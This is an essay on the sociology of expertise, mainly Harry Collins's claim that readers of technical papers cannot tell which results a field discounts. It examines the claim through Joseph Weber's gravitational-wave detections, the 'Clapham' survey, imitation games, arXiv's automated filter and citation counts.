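# Primary source knowledge and the misreading of AI research by outsiders

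## What primary source knowledge is

Primary source knowledge is what a non-expert learns from a field's technical papers without taking part in its community. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described the idea in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Collins has since argued that such knowledge misleads people because papers rarely record which results the field takes seriously. He based this argument on decades spent among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. If the argument holds generally, it also applies to journalists, commentators and officials who work directly from AI preprints (papers made public before peer review), company reports and forum posts.

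The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, later wrote papers claiming that high doses of vitamin C could cure cancer. Very few scientists believed him. Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017), in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, use the case to show that working scientists disregard some published papers, whatever the author's reputation. On their account, someone who came across Pauling's papers in a library would see a famous name and a technical argument, but could not tell how his colleagues had received them.

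### Five levels of knowing a field

In *The Periodic Table of Expertises 1*, a chapter of their 2007 book, Collins and Evans begin to sort all kinds of expertise into one table. The row for specialist knowledge has five levels.

| Level | How a person gets it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Picking up a stray fact, of the sort found on a pub coaster | Answering a quiz question |
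| Popular understanding | Reading serious journalism and popular books | Grasping the meaning of settled science |
| Primary source knowledge | Reading the field's own technical papers | Following the published arguments |
| Interactional expertise | Talking with the field's members for a long time | Discussing and judging the work without being able to do it |
| Contributory expertise | Training and working in the field | Doing the work and adding to it |

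Collins and Evans put the main gap in their five levels between the third, primary source knowledge, and the fourth, interactional expertise. Their reason is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and in some cases cannot. The standard example is riding a bicycle, which no description can teach a beginner to do. The three lower levels need only the tacit knowledge that nearly everyone acquires by growing up in a society, such as fluency in its language, while the upper two need the tacit knowledge of the specialty.

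Much of that is collective tacit knowledge, which a group holds and newcomers learn by living or working among its members. It includes knowing what to read. No physicist has time to read everything relevant to a specialty, and Collins argues in *Rejecting knowledge claims*, a 2011 working paper, that physicists learn during their training which journals and authors to read and which to ignore. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) call knowing what not to read a professional skill that scientists build through long face-to-face contact with other experts. According to Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, most of the important discussion is spoken and takes place in closed groups, so an outsider cannot get it by downloading the papers.

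Collins and his colleague Martin Weinel use the term "domain-specific discrimination" for an insider's ability to tell which claims and people in a field are credible. It is how gravitational-wave physicists knew not to read a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, the founder of their field.

Interactional expertise is fluency in a specialty's language and judgements, gained through long conversation with its members, without doing the work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work and add to it. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a person can understand a practice through talk alone, well enough to match practitioners in technical judgement, and still be unable to perform it. Many people find this odd, and Collins and Evans call the strongest version a bold conjecture and accept that it may be wrong. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) concede in *Virtual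 diversity* that the line between these two upper levels of expertise is fuzzy. Technical managers, for example, contribute a great deal to a project through conversation and decisions, without touching the apparatus.

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) counts specialist journalists among the people who work through interactional expertise. A reporter who has talked to a field's members for years may therefore have this expertise, while a physicist from another specialty who has only read the field's papers may not.

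### Credibility, truth and deadlines

Collins's claim is only about credibility, meaning how seriously a community takes a result, and not about whether the result is true. A field can ignore a paper that later turns out to be right. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins, 2018) defines an expert as someone who has learned a specialist community's ways from the inside, whether or not that person is right. Two such people can disagree fiercely and both still be experts. The definition covers astrologers as well as astronomers, so it gives no reason by itself to trust a community's verdict.

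In *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Evans asked why anyone should specially value scientists' advice if scientists have no special access to the truth, and they looked for the answer in expertise and experience. Time also matters. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins repeats the line "the speed of politics is faster than the speed of scientific consensus formation" from the 2007 book. A health minister cannot wait for scientists to settle a dispute. Collins and colleagues argue that for someone who must decide now, the field's current consensus is the best technical input available, even though it may change. Their claim doesn't extend to a historian looking back after thirty years, who has other resources.

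The claim also does not oblige anyone to do what scientists recommend. Collins allows a government to override technical advice on political grounds such as cost, provided that it states those grounds and does not present them as a scientific finding. He criticizes Thabo Mbeki, the South African president, for breaking this condition. In 1999 Mbeki urged members of parliament to read about the dangers of an AIDS drug on the internet.

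It is harder to tell how strong the claim is meant to be. Early in their 2017 paper, Collins and colleagues set out to show that citizens cannot separate the papers a field takes seriously from those it does not. In the conclusion, they write that membership of the expert community "may be the only way" to learn the difference. They also mention an exception, the published comments and replies in which disputes occasionally appear. The 2011 working paper is milder still. It suggests that experts could explain some of their criteria to outsiders, who might then stop treating every sign of controversy on the internet as evidence of a live dispute. This milder version seems the better one to test. In effect, it claims that papers usually omit how the field regards them, and that reading more papers is a poor way to find out.

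### Why papers make outsiders feel competent

Readers do not notice that papers leave this out, and *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) offers part of the explanation. The historian Steven Shapin studied Robert Boyle's reports on his air-pump experiments around 1660, which helped set the pattern for experimental science. In Boyle's programme, an event that only one person had witnessed did not yet count as a matter of fact, so he staged trials before assemblies and named the Oxford professors who attended. He also hoped that others would repeat the work, but the pump was expensive and unreliable, and after five or six years he had heard of only one or two other usable pumps. That left the written report, which Boyle filled with so much circumstantial detail that readers could picture an experiment they had never seen. Shapin calls this virtual witnessing.

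Collins applies the idea to modern journals. Shapin emphasizes the detail in Boyle's writing, whereas Collins emphasizes the impersonal passive voice of the scientific paper, which makes it seem objective. In both cases readers feel that they were present, when they have only read somebody's account.

Collins has a second explanation, which he calls "distance lends enchantment". The further people stand from scientific work, he told Physics Today, the more decisively perfect, or decisively wrong, it looks to them. Those close to an experiment know how much judgement goes into it. If a second team repeats an experiment and finds nothing, the failure counts against the original result only if that team did the work competently. Experimental skill is largely tacit, so the two sides can argue about that indefinitely. Outsiders see little of this and can end up more certain than the people in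 the laboratory. Collins is generalising from case histories and offers no measurements of anyone's confidence.

Collins does have a good illustration. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American observatory that later detected gravitational waves, and Collins and Evans reprint part of the transcript. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the level LIGO needed, and that LIGO's arms, a hundred times longer, would supply the rest of the sensitivity. At this point in the transcript, Collins stops to tell readers of the book he was writing that anyone who had followed the physics so far should try to work out what he said next.

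He asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which LIGO would need to get enough light into its longer arms. It had not. Barish agreed that a new arrangement could bring new sources of noise, though he classed them as "technical" rather than fundamental. Collins suggests that a reader who understood every sentence but still had no idea what to ask had gained the feeling of understanding from a clear exposition. The point is persuasive when one tries the exercise, but nobody counted how many readers failed, and the exposition was a sociologist's book, not a physics paper.

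### The imitation games

Collins also needs to show that conversation supplies what reading does not, and his main evidence is his own experience. He has no physics degree. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly every conference and workshop the gravitational-wave physicists held, and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He then took part in two imitation games. In these games, which are based on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, an outsider tries to answer questions as a member of a group would.

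For the first, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which another physicist from the field and Collins each answered. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists received both sets of answers and tried to pick out the real physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

The rules of the test helped Collins pass. He and Evans acknowledge that they banned mathematical questions, avoided personal ones and edited the answers to remove stylistic giveaways. *Spot the physicist*, a review of the 2007 book in Physics World, argues that a single mathematical problem would have exposed him, and notes that an experimental physicist in the field called mathematics central to the job. The reviewer would also rather trust a physicist from another specialty to referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass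 the test.

The second game, in 2015, bears on that last point. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes eight new questions from a Cardiff physics professor. One was whether analysts could disentangle two signals from identical pairs of neutron stars that merged a second apart, and another was which telescopes astronomers should point at the sky when an alert reaches them a day late. This time Collins added comparison groups: three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each answer from one to four, for a maximum total of 32, without knowing who had written it. Group figures are averages.

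| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists marked Collins two points below their colleagues and six above the physicists from outside the specialty. This counts against the reviewer's view, although the questions mostly called for explanations and so did not test the calculation and data handling that the reviewer had in mind. The social scientists with no connection to the subject gave everyone much the same mark. Two physicists from another university marked the answers later. One gave the groups similar marks, while the other gave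 the specialists 25 and Collins 19. Collins finds the second result puzzling and tentatively attributes it to style.

The numbers are small, and Collins, the person under test, invented the theory. A larger problem is that nobody took part who had only read the papers. Collins reads them too, so he did not learn by conversation alone. The games show that an outsider who spends years among physicists can become fluent in their subject, but not whether a determined reader could do the same.

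The scores are also weak evidence about judging credibility, because no question asked which papers or people to believe. By 2015 Collins was attending about one meeting a year, and he reported that he had lost domain-specific discrimination for a good part of the community, yet he still scored 25. His evidence for the loss is the email he kept from the first two days after LIGO's first detection. It came from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20; a few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. He could read the messages but often could not judge how seriously to take them. When he told one physicist that an argument in the emails seemed very weird, the physicist agreed, then added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins's trouble with the emails is better evidence than his score about the ability to judge credibility, which readers of papers are supposed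 to lack.

### Who knew the missing fact

One of Collins's mistakes in the second game was about what noise a detector escapes by going underground. He was sure that the physicists had answered this question wrongly. He thought the main problem was wind, because moving air changes density and the change tugs very slightly on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view a decade before, but physicists had since found the effect to be small and had come to worry about seismic ripples in the ground instead. Collins blames his error on lost contact with the community. Yet he also quotes a 2011 review article that states the newer view plainly, so an outsider who kept up with the literature could have got the answer right without meeting anyone.

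Not every outsider's error comes from a lack of primary source knowledge. The fact that the reader missed may have been in the source, known to insiders but not in print, or unknown to insiders too. Only the second case is the failure that Collins describes. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* set off the scare over autism and the MMR vaccine, but it contained no evidence of a link to that vaccine, as Collins and colleagues point out, and a careful reader could have seen this. Somebody who learned in 2000 that wind was the main cause was mistaken along with the physicists, so talking to them would not have helped. But when the physicist known for weird arguments sent his message, an outsider needed primary source knowledge, because colleagues knew what to make of it and nothing in the text told the reader.

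## How gravitational-wave physicists decided which papers to ignore

For nearly thirty years, Joseph Weber published claims that he had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists spent years checking the early claims. Later they ignored some of his papers and attacked others in leading journals, and by 1996 they had stopped reading his work on the subject.

### The bar detectors

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that large masses send out tiny ripples in space, called gravitational waves, when they accelerate. Weber, at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a heavy aluminium bar hung in a vacuum. A passing wave should make the bar ring faintly, and crystals attached to it would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. His first large bar was working well by January 1965, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational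 Wave Detectors* (2010), and two years later he reported the first possible signals.

A bar also jumps for reasons other than gravitational waves, so Weber compared two. In 1969 he announced that bars in Maryland and at Argonne National Laboratory, about 1,000 kilometres away, had jumped at the same moments far too often for chance. He could check this by shifting one bar's recording in time and counting again. Accidental coincidences should be just as common after the shift, so only an excess without the shift counts as a signal. Feiten's seminar notes on Collins's early work, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, give Weber's rate as about seven events a day.

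In *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, a 2010 essay that Nautilus later republished, the physicist and philosopher of science Allan Franklin puts the rate of events Weber reported at about a thousand times what general relativity led physicists to expect. But Weber also reported that the events peaked every 24 hours, when his detectors pointed at the centre of the galaxy. James Levine, who went on to build a rival detector at IBM with Richard Garwin, recalled that this pattern did most to persuade him and others to try to repeat the work. The pattern later disappeared. Franklin notes that the peaks should have come every 12 hours anyway, because gravitational waves pass straight through the Earth.

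All attempts to repeat Weber's result failed. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) describes several of them. Anthony Tyson at Bell Laboratories built a more sensitive detector and saw nothing in three months. Levine and Garwin found no signals either, and Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow concluded that short pulses were too rare to account for what Weber had reported. Franklin counts six failed experiments and the 2010 review counts about ten groups, but the histories agree that by 1975 almost nobody in the field believed Weber had detected gravitational waves. Weber defended his results until he died in 2000.

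### Silence and its exceptions

In 1976 Weber and his collaborators published a detailed reply to his critics. Some had accused him of choosing his threshold, the size above which a jump counts as an event, to get the best result. He showed the data at a series of thresholds, and the excess of coincidences persisted over a wide range of them.

Nobody answered, and apart from Weber's own citations, Collins found only one citation of this paper and one of a 1977 letter to *Nature* in which Weber described his precautions against bias. Franklin repeated the search a few years later and found seven citations of the two by 1981, none of them very positive. He suspects the database had improved. Both men agree that the papers had no effect.

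This silence could easily mislead someone who read only the journals. They would find a claim, several criticisms, a careful reply to one of them, and then nothing. They might reasonably suppose that Weber had won the point.

Weber did get formal answers on two later occasions. One concerned neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Physicists trying to catch neutrinos from the sun had used a tank of 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid. In 1984 Weber proposed that a sapphire crystal small enough to hold in one hand would be enough. He calculated that neutrino scattering in a stiff crystal containing N scatterers would grow with N² rather than N. N is around 10²³ for a crystal that size, so the difference is enormous. He also reported measuring the predicted kind of push on a crystal in experiments.

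Physicists took the trouble to refute this. Several theorists published objections to the calculation, and one of them, P. F. Smith, put the expected force 23 orders of magnitude below Weber's figure. Other groups built sensitive balances to look for the force, and in 1994 one of them reported that any such force from solar neutrinos was less than 1/530 of what Weber's results implied. In 1988, after the theoretical criticisms had appeared, a refereed journal published another of Weber's papers on the subject. A referee told Collins that he had recommended it, although the effect seemed impossible, because Weber described his apparatus, had calibrated it and had run a control with lead. He said it would be "a very dangerous thing to say" that the paper should be rejected just because it could not be true.

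Franklin concludes from this that a scientist can lose credibility on one subject and keep some of it on another. So even a reader who had somehow learned that physicists no longer trusted Weber would not have known how they would judge his neutrino papers.

The other occasion involved money, because Weber was arguing that his bars were far more sensitive than accepted theory allowed while physicists were seeking funds for LIGO, which would cost vastly more than a bar. In 1989 he and a group of Italian physicists reported that bars in Rome and Maryland had produced signals at the same time as each other, and at roughly the same time as the neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987. On the accepted theory of the detectors, the star would have had to turn the equivalent of 2,400 suns into gravitational waves to produce those signals. Collins and colleagues recount that *Physical Review* rejected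 the paper, then published a critique of it, and then refused to publish a response.

It is odd for a journal to publish a critique of a paper it had rejected. *Tantalus and the aliens* (Collins 1999) explains such attacks by distinguishing between two audiences. The inner audience is the core group working on the problem. Its members share an understanding of which papers are dead, and they normally respond to another one with "Ho hum - more of this". The outer audience includes funders, policymakers and scientists in other specialties, whom Collins calls strangers. They lack that shared understanding and may believe the paper. This usually does no harm to the core group, but it matters when strangers help to decide whether a large project is funded.

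Collins found that the core group mostly ignored Weber's positive papers of the early 1980s, while the argument with him continued at conferences and in other informal settings. Between about 1985 and 1995, high-profile scientists attacked his papers in prestigious journals. Collins attributes this partly to the fight over LIGO's funding and to a worry that members of Congress would get the wrong impression. After that, scientists went back to ignoring Weber's papers. The Tantalus of Collins's title is the figure in Greek myth who forever reaches for food and water he can't get. Collins uses him as an image of scientists trying to remove every last doubt about a claim.

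The dates fit this explanation, but Weber's claims had also changed. His new 1984 theories gave theorists a definite calculation to check, so some might have replied even without a budget to protect. Collins says only that funding was part of the reason.

If he is right, a published rebuttal doesn't reliably show how seriously a field took the original claim. Neutrino physicists answered Weber because they thought his idea deserved consideration, while gravitational-wave physicists answered him at least partly because they feared that other people would take him seriously. The two episodes look much alike in the journals. Either kind of rebuttal at least warned outsiders that specialists thought Weber was wrong, a warning they didn't get about the papers that nobody bothered to attack.

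In one of those papers, from 1996, Weber and B. Radak compared the pulses recorded by Weber's detectors with gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes of high-energy radiation from space, and claimed a connection. In the late 1990s Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists about the paper and found nobody who had read it. He and his colleagues later wrote that the claim would have merited a Nobel Prize if it had been correct.

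A discovery of this size, announced by the man who founded the field, should have attracted at least a few curious readers unless everyone had already decided against it, although scientists leave plenty of papers unread and Collins's inquiry was informal. The journal, *Il Nuovo Cimento*, was not very prestigious among these physicists, but Collins and colleagues add that its reputation was not bad enough to justify telling the public to disregard everything in it. The text looked respectable enough that it later passed the automated filter that screens submissions to the preprint server arXiv.

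### The "John Clapham" survey

Collins had inferred what physicists thought of Weber's last paper from the fact that they had not read it. In late 2010 he got a chance to ask them directly about a similar paper. A member of the physics department at an established university, whom Collins calls "John Clapham", sent him an article arguing that LIGO could not work. Clapham argued that the effect LIGO was looking for would appear only if the light in its arms passed through an insulating material, but the light travels through a vacuum. If he was right, an international effort costing about a billion dollars had been bound to fail.

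The article had equations and clear figures and had appeared in a journal called *Progress in Physics*. A gravitational-wave physicist told Collins it was professionally done. Collins emailed it to a dozen scientists in the field with a questionnaire, and ten replied. Five were very senior, three were leading theorists and two were more junior but well-established analysts. *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (Collins, 2014) presents the results, and an earlier working paper gives the answers.

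| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Had you heard of the journal? | 2 | 8 |
| Had you heard of the author? | 1 | 9 |
| Had you heard of this paper? | 0 | 10 |
| Had you heard of related papers by the author? | 1 | 9 |
| Will you study the paper further? | 0 | 10 |
| Will you ask anyone else's opinion of it? | 2 | 8 |

Collins defends the small sample by arguing that every member of a field held together by a common language represents the group, so he was not taking an average. He adds that the general tone of the replies was clear after the first two. This is reasonable up to a point, since ten refusals out of ten from people of that standing are unlikely to be a fluke. But it assumes that specialists share a view, which is part of what the survey was supposed to find out.

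A bigger weakness is that Collins sent out only one paper. One respondent said he had a folder of about 800 papers that he had downloaded and not yet read. He wrote that he received many good papers every day and did not get to very good ones slightly outside his own work. He might well have declined to study a sound paper too. Sending out a mainstream paper alongside Clapham's would have shown how much of the refusal was about Clapham. Collins had also told the physicists that he wanted to know only what they did "when you come across papers like this", which hinted that something was wrong with the paper.

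The written comments are more informative than the counts. One physicist saw "markers of 'crankness'" all over the paper, and another placed it on planet Clapham, only loosely connected to the rest of reality. Collins used the replies to list eight grounds on which specialists reject a paper. He then asked which of them an outsider could use, taking himself as a test case. He knew more than the public but less than the physicists, so he reasoned that if he could not use a ground, people with less experience of physics could not either.

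| Ground for rejecting the paper | Could an outsider use it, in Collins's view? |
|---|---|
| Training steers attention towards some literature and away from the rest | No |
| The style is wrong in ways that are hard to put into words | No |
| The physicist has never heard of the journal | No, because an outsider does not know which journals a physicist ought to have heard of |
| The physicist has never heard of the author | No, for the same reason |
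| The physicist has never come across this paper or similar ones by the author | No, for the same reason |
| The author has achieved little in science | No, because an outsider lacks a standard for judging the record |
| The same few people write for the journal and cite each other | Perhaps, though it is hard to make this into a rule |
| The paper attacks relativity, and such attacks are past their sell-by date | Collins could, but he thinks less expert readers could not |

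Four respondents noticed how often Clapham cited himself and a small set of papers in obscure journals. One of them pointed out that Collins cited himself at a similar rate. Collins accepts this and explains that he had been studying the same group of physicists since 1972. Someone who only counted self-citations might have rejected both men's work.

Collins uses the phrase "past its sell-by date" for a claim that was considered, rejected, and is now ignored even though papers still defend it. One senior theorist wrote that he had completely ignored articles like Clapham's since the mid-1990s. Collins observes that the theorist was being generous, because most physicists had been ignoring attacks on relativity for decades.

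He seems too pessimistic about what an outsider could find out. Most of the ten had never heard of the journal or the author, and some searched the web, as anyone else would. One looked at the journal's website and found that a few authors filled most issues and that its editors often acted as referees. Another searched for Clapham and found a respectable university affiliation, but no article from the past decade in a journal the physicist trusted much. An outsider could find the same list of articles but might not know which journals to trust.

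The journal's website offered plainer evidence of its standing. The first volume of 2006 came with an open letter from the editor-in-chief and an accompanying declaration that complained of "deplorable censorship" by major journals and of blacklists of dissenting scientists. Collins doubts that an outsider would know what to make of this, since there is nothing wrong with opposing the establishment. That would be a fair objection if the outsider were trying to judge whether Clapham was right. But Collins's claim is about credibility, and the editors' complaint that the mainstream rejects their authors shows an outsider how the mainstream regards them.

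Some evidence supports him. A very experienced physicist from another field, who read a draft of the study, searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags". He thought that even a physicist in a different specialty would struggle to judge. So two competent people searched for the same man and formed different impressions. Nobody tested the question directly by giving the task to a group of lay readers.

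The sell-by date is also less mysterious than it sounds, because several of the physicists gave reasons that anyone could look up. They wrote that many experiments had shown light travels at the same speed in every direction, and that other experiments would have revealed Clapham's effects if they were real. Another theorist said he could dismiss the paper at once because his own earlier calculations contradicted it. Collins discounts this answer, arguing that the calculations rested on the premises Clapham disputed. Even so, some of what he classes as insiders' knowledge was shorthand for published evidence.

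The physicists knew they were taking a risk. One mentioned the danger of missing an unknown Einstein. Another thought it possible in principle that Clapham had seen something everyone else had missed, but said that finding out would take enormous effort. Collins argues only that their response was a sound basis for policy, and that even Clapham would agree if he had to choose without knowing which side of the dispute he was on. One paper that specialists found unconvincing did not justify redirecting the search for gravitational waves.

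LIGO's announcement of a detection in 2016 vindicated the gravitational-wave physicists. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016) report in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* that within days of the announcement, at least two full papers disputing or reinterpreting the detection had appeared on viXra, a preprint server for alternative physics. Mainstream physicists ignored those papers too.

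### Franklin's objection

Franklin agrees that physicists stopped believing Weber by 1975 and soon stopped answering him. He and Collins spent years disagreeing about why.

Collins based his account on interviews he conducted during the dispute. He argued that the failed replications could not settle the matter by themselves, because the two sides could always disagree about who had done the work competently. He called this problem the experimenters' regress. Physicists could tell that a detector was good only if it gave the right result, and they did not yet know what that was. Those who had found nothing could therefore have blamed their own detectors. Other practitioners criticized five of the six negative experiments, and according to Feiten's notes, these critics included opponents of Weber.

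So physicists looked for other ways to judge, according to Collins. In his interviews they mentioned the experimenters' personalities and past failures, the size and prestige of their universities, and even their nationality. Collins thought the decisive role was played by a scientist he called Q, whom he later identified as Garwin. Q set out to end the affair with a forceful publication. A member of Q's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting a negative result "would have just sunk without trace".

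Feiten points out a gap in this argument, since physicists may have used unscientific criteria even though good scientific ones were available. Franklin argues that good ones were available and that the community used them.

He sets out the evidence in his 2010 essay and in *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry now written with Slobodan Perovic. Weber's critics exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. When Weber said that they were processing their signals in the wrong way, they reanalysed their data by his preferred method and still found nothing. They also calibrated their detectors with pulses of known energy, which the detectors registered. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could his critics when they used his method of analysis.

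Weber had also made mistakes. He admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences between his detectors. He also once reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart. Franklin concludes that the community made a reasoned judgement, though it followed no formal rule about how many errors are too many.

Collins replied that calibration need not have settled anything, because a physicist can always dispute whether an artificial pulse is a good substitute for a gravitational wave. One researcher did at the time, arguing that a jolt to one end of a bar differs from a wave acting on the whole bar. In a note on *Changing Order* (1985), his book on replication, Collins says that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the test. He also protests that Franklin misread him, and that he had never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational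 or that replication was impossible.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin concedes that the gravity-wave case is "not at all typical" and writes that the substitute signal used for calibration is clearly adequate in most experiments. This limits how far anyone can generalize from Weber, in either direction.

Collins also objected that Franklin had considered only published work, according to *SSK.O. ?*, a historian's essay in Shells and Pebbles that sides with Franklin. Collins thought the interviews showed Weber to be much less isolated than he appeared in print. The historian was not persuaded, because other scientists had turned every later detection claim into a null result, regardless of how isolated Weber was.

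Franklin and Collins eventually wrote about the dispute together in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016). They agree that the acceptance of scientific results is partly social. They still disagree about method and about what particular people intended, but now regard this as an ordinary disagreement between historians.

Franklin drew his evidence in this dispute largely from published sources. Garwin had challenged Weber's detection in *Physics Today* in 1974. In the same year, Garwin and Levine used a computer simulation to show that adjusting the threshold to maximize the result could produce a signal where none existed. If the reasons for disbelieving Weber were in print, a diligent reader of the whole literature could have found them without meeting a physicist.

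Physicists had also rejected Weber's detections in print. In 1978 Tyson and a colleague, R. P. Giffard, published a review of gravitational-wave astronomy. They noted that several careful searches had failed to find Weber's bursts and concluded that it was "erroneous" to interpret his events as gravitational waves. Here Franklin's evidence counts against Collins. Even if the 1996 paper gave no sign of how physicists regarded Weber's detections, a reader who looked for a review of the subject could have found out.

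A reader who went further would have found Weber claiming in 1984 that other observers had confirmed all the Maryland results since 1980. He cited two groups. One was his own collaboration with physicists in Rome, and its signal was significant in only one of three periods of data, all from nine days in July 1978. The other, at Stanford, had not claimed a detection and had used its data to set an upper limit on gravitational waves. A patient reader could have discovered this by looking up both papers, but would have found it harder to judge how much the Rome result was worth. Kennefick (2014), in *Relativistic Lighthouses*, thinks only physicists are likely to have much success judging how well other physicists have done their work.

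Franklin's success does not show that a lay reader would have managed with the journals alone, because he is a physicist and knew how the story had ended. His 2010 essay also quotes Collins's interviews and a private exchange with one of the experimenters who tested the neutrino claim. Some of Weber's critics were far harsher about him when they talked to Franklin than in their publications. One critic told Collins a secondhand story about Weber twisting all the knobs until he got a signal, then trying one threshold after another until a peak appeared. In print, that suspicion took the form of a simulation by Garwin and Levine.

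A reader of the journals could thus have learned that physicists rejected Weber's detections, though not how completely they had lost patience with him. No review article stated the rejection plainly until Tyson and Giffard's, about three years after the consensus of 1975. Clapham's readers were probably worse off. None of the ten physicists had heard of his paper before Collins sent it to them, so it is unlikely that anyone in the field had published a verdict on it.

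## Whether the text alone shows that a paper is discounted

Specialists discounted both John Clapham's article about LIGO and Joseph Weber's 1996 paper on gamma-ray bursts, although each looked like competent physics. The preprint server arXiv uses an automated filter to find submissions that need a closer look. According to Collins and colleagues, the filter would have flagged Clapham's article, but it did not flag Weber's.

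In their 2017 paper, they treat the filter as a stand-in for an outsider who has only the text. They reason that if a program built on more than half a million scientific papers could not recognize work that specialists had discounted, members of the public probably could not either.

### The arXiv filter

The filter first compares how often technical keywords, and combinations of them, occur in a submission with how often they occur in papers from each research community that uses arXiv. It flags a submission that matches none of these communities. It then checks style rather than subject, using only the most common words, such as "the" and "of". Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv and one of the three authors, has found that the frequencies of these words also help identify members of a scientific community. The filter allows for people writing in a second language.

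Human moderators review the flagged papers and decide whether each is of enough interest to researchers to go online. arXiv generally posts the rest without further review.

Ginsparg compared the filter's flags with the moderators' decisions for the year from July 2014. arXiv received 55,667 physics submissions in that time and rejected 537, about 1%. The filter had flagged 88% of the rejects, excluding papers it could not process, such as those that were too short or not in English. Moderators also moved 302 papers into "general physics", a low-status category, and the filter had flagged 91% of those.

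The 88% figure probably overstates how well the filter works. Moderators can choose to examine unflagged papers, but most of these go straight online, so a poor paper that the filter missed would rarely be among the rejected papers. Collins and colleagues also do not say how many acceptable papers the filter flagged, and a filter that flagged half of all papers might catch most of the bad ones and still be of little use to a reader.

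Some fringe papers can be recognized from their text, though, and not only by their vocabulary. Kelk and Devine (2012) compared 40 physics papers from arXiv and viXra, the server for alternative physics. The arXiv authors always had a university or similar affiliation, while the viXra authors had one 35% of the time. The arXiv papers were longer and had more than twice as many references in total (521 against 230), but the viXra papers had slightly more numbered equations. Affiliation is an imperfect guide, since Clapham had one.

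To find out whether some discounted papers lacked such signs, Collins and his co-author Luis Reyes-Galindo each chose two. Collins chose Weber's 1996 paper and the 1989 report that bar detectors in Rome and Maryland had responded to a supernova, both from gravitational-wave physics. Reyes-Galindo, who had trained as a physicist, chose papers on subjects he had worked on.

One was a 2015 paper by V. M. Mostepanenko, a respected theorist, on the Casimir effect, a tiny force between surfaces that are very close together. In the early 2000s, physicists argued about whether anyone could measure this force as precisely as Mostepanenko and his collaborators claimed, and about which of two models of a metal surface to use to interpret the measurements. Neither side won, and by 2011 younger researchers had moved on to other problems. The 2015 paper returned to the original arguments. A specialist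 said that people in the know would look at such papers and say "oh no, not this again!", but added that the papers were technically correct.

The other was a 1978 article by R. T. Beyer on the pressure that sound exerts. As a student, Reyes-Galindo helped write a paper that used Beyer's definition of this pressure. The senior author, a physicist who had published several papers on acoustics, approved the reference because Beyer's article had appeared in a highly ranked journal, had plenty of citations and included an interesting history of the idea. A referee who was a core member of the field immediately saw a problem that the senior author had missed. The referee objected that the article belonged to "a silly polemic" of the 1970s and that citing it might restart the argument.

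The filter passed all four papers, although it would have sent the supernova paper to a moderator to decide which category it belonged in.

This result is unsurprising, because Collins and Reyes-Galindo were looking for competent papers by competent specialists, and the filter detects papers that don't read like the work of specialists. They had to choose papers this way because, on their theory, only insiders can recognize the right kind. But we can't tell from four hand-picked papers how common such cases are, and a reader would need to know that before giving up on judging papers by their text. Two of the four are also doubtful examples. The case against Beyer's article depends on one referee, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that some physicists still thought highly of Mostepanenko's work.

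The filter is also a poor substitute for a person because it counts words and cannot follow an argument. The supernova paper called the energy implied by its signals "abnormal" and did not interpret the signals, which might well have made a human reader pause. No lay reader has read half a million papers, though, so the filter is probably better at detecting odd style. Collins and colleagues call it a generous proxy for a non-expert, which seems right about style but wrong about content.

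### Citation counts

A reader suspicious of a paper might next check how often other scientists had cited it. In August 2015, Collins and colleagues looked up the citation counts for their four papers and for Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on autism.

| Paper | Citations | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Weber, 1996 | 8 | Three from Collins, one from a journalist, one from Weber's wife and three of the usual kind |
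| Supernova, 1989 | 67 | Fewer than ten in the previous five years, nearly all from Russian authors |
| Beyer, 1978 | 93 | A steady flow since publication |
| Mostepanenko, 2015 | 5 | Two from Mostepanenko, one from close collaborators and one that was highly critical |
| Wakefield, 1998 | 2,142 | More than 30 in 2015 alone |

Wakefield's paper had by far the most citations, even though Google Scholar marked it as retracted. Unusually, its notoriety had spread well beyond specialists. Beyer's paper had caused no public scandal, and its 93 citations showed no sign of the old quarrel.

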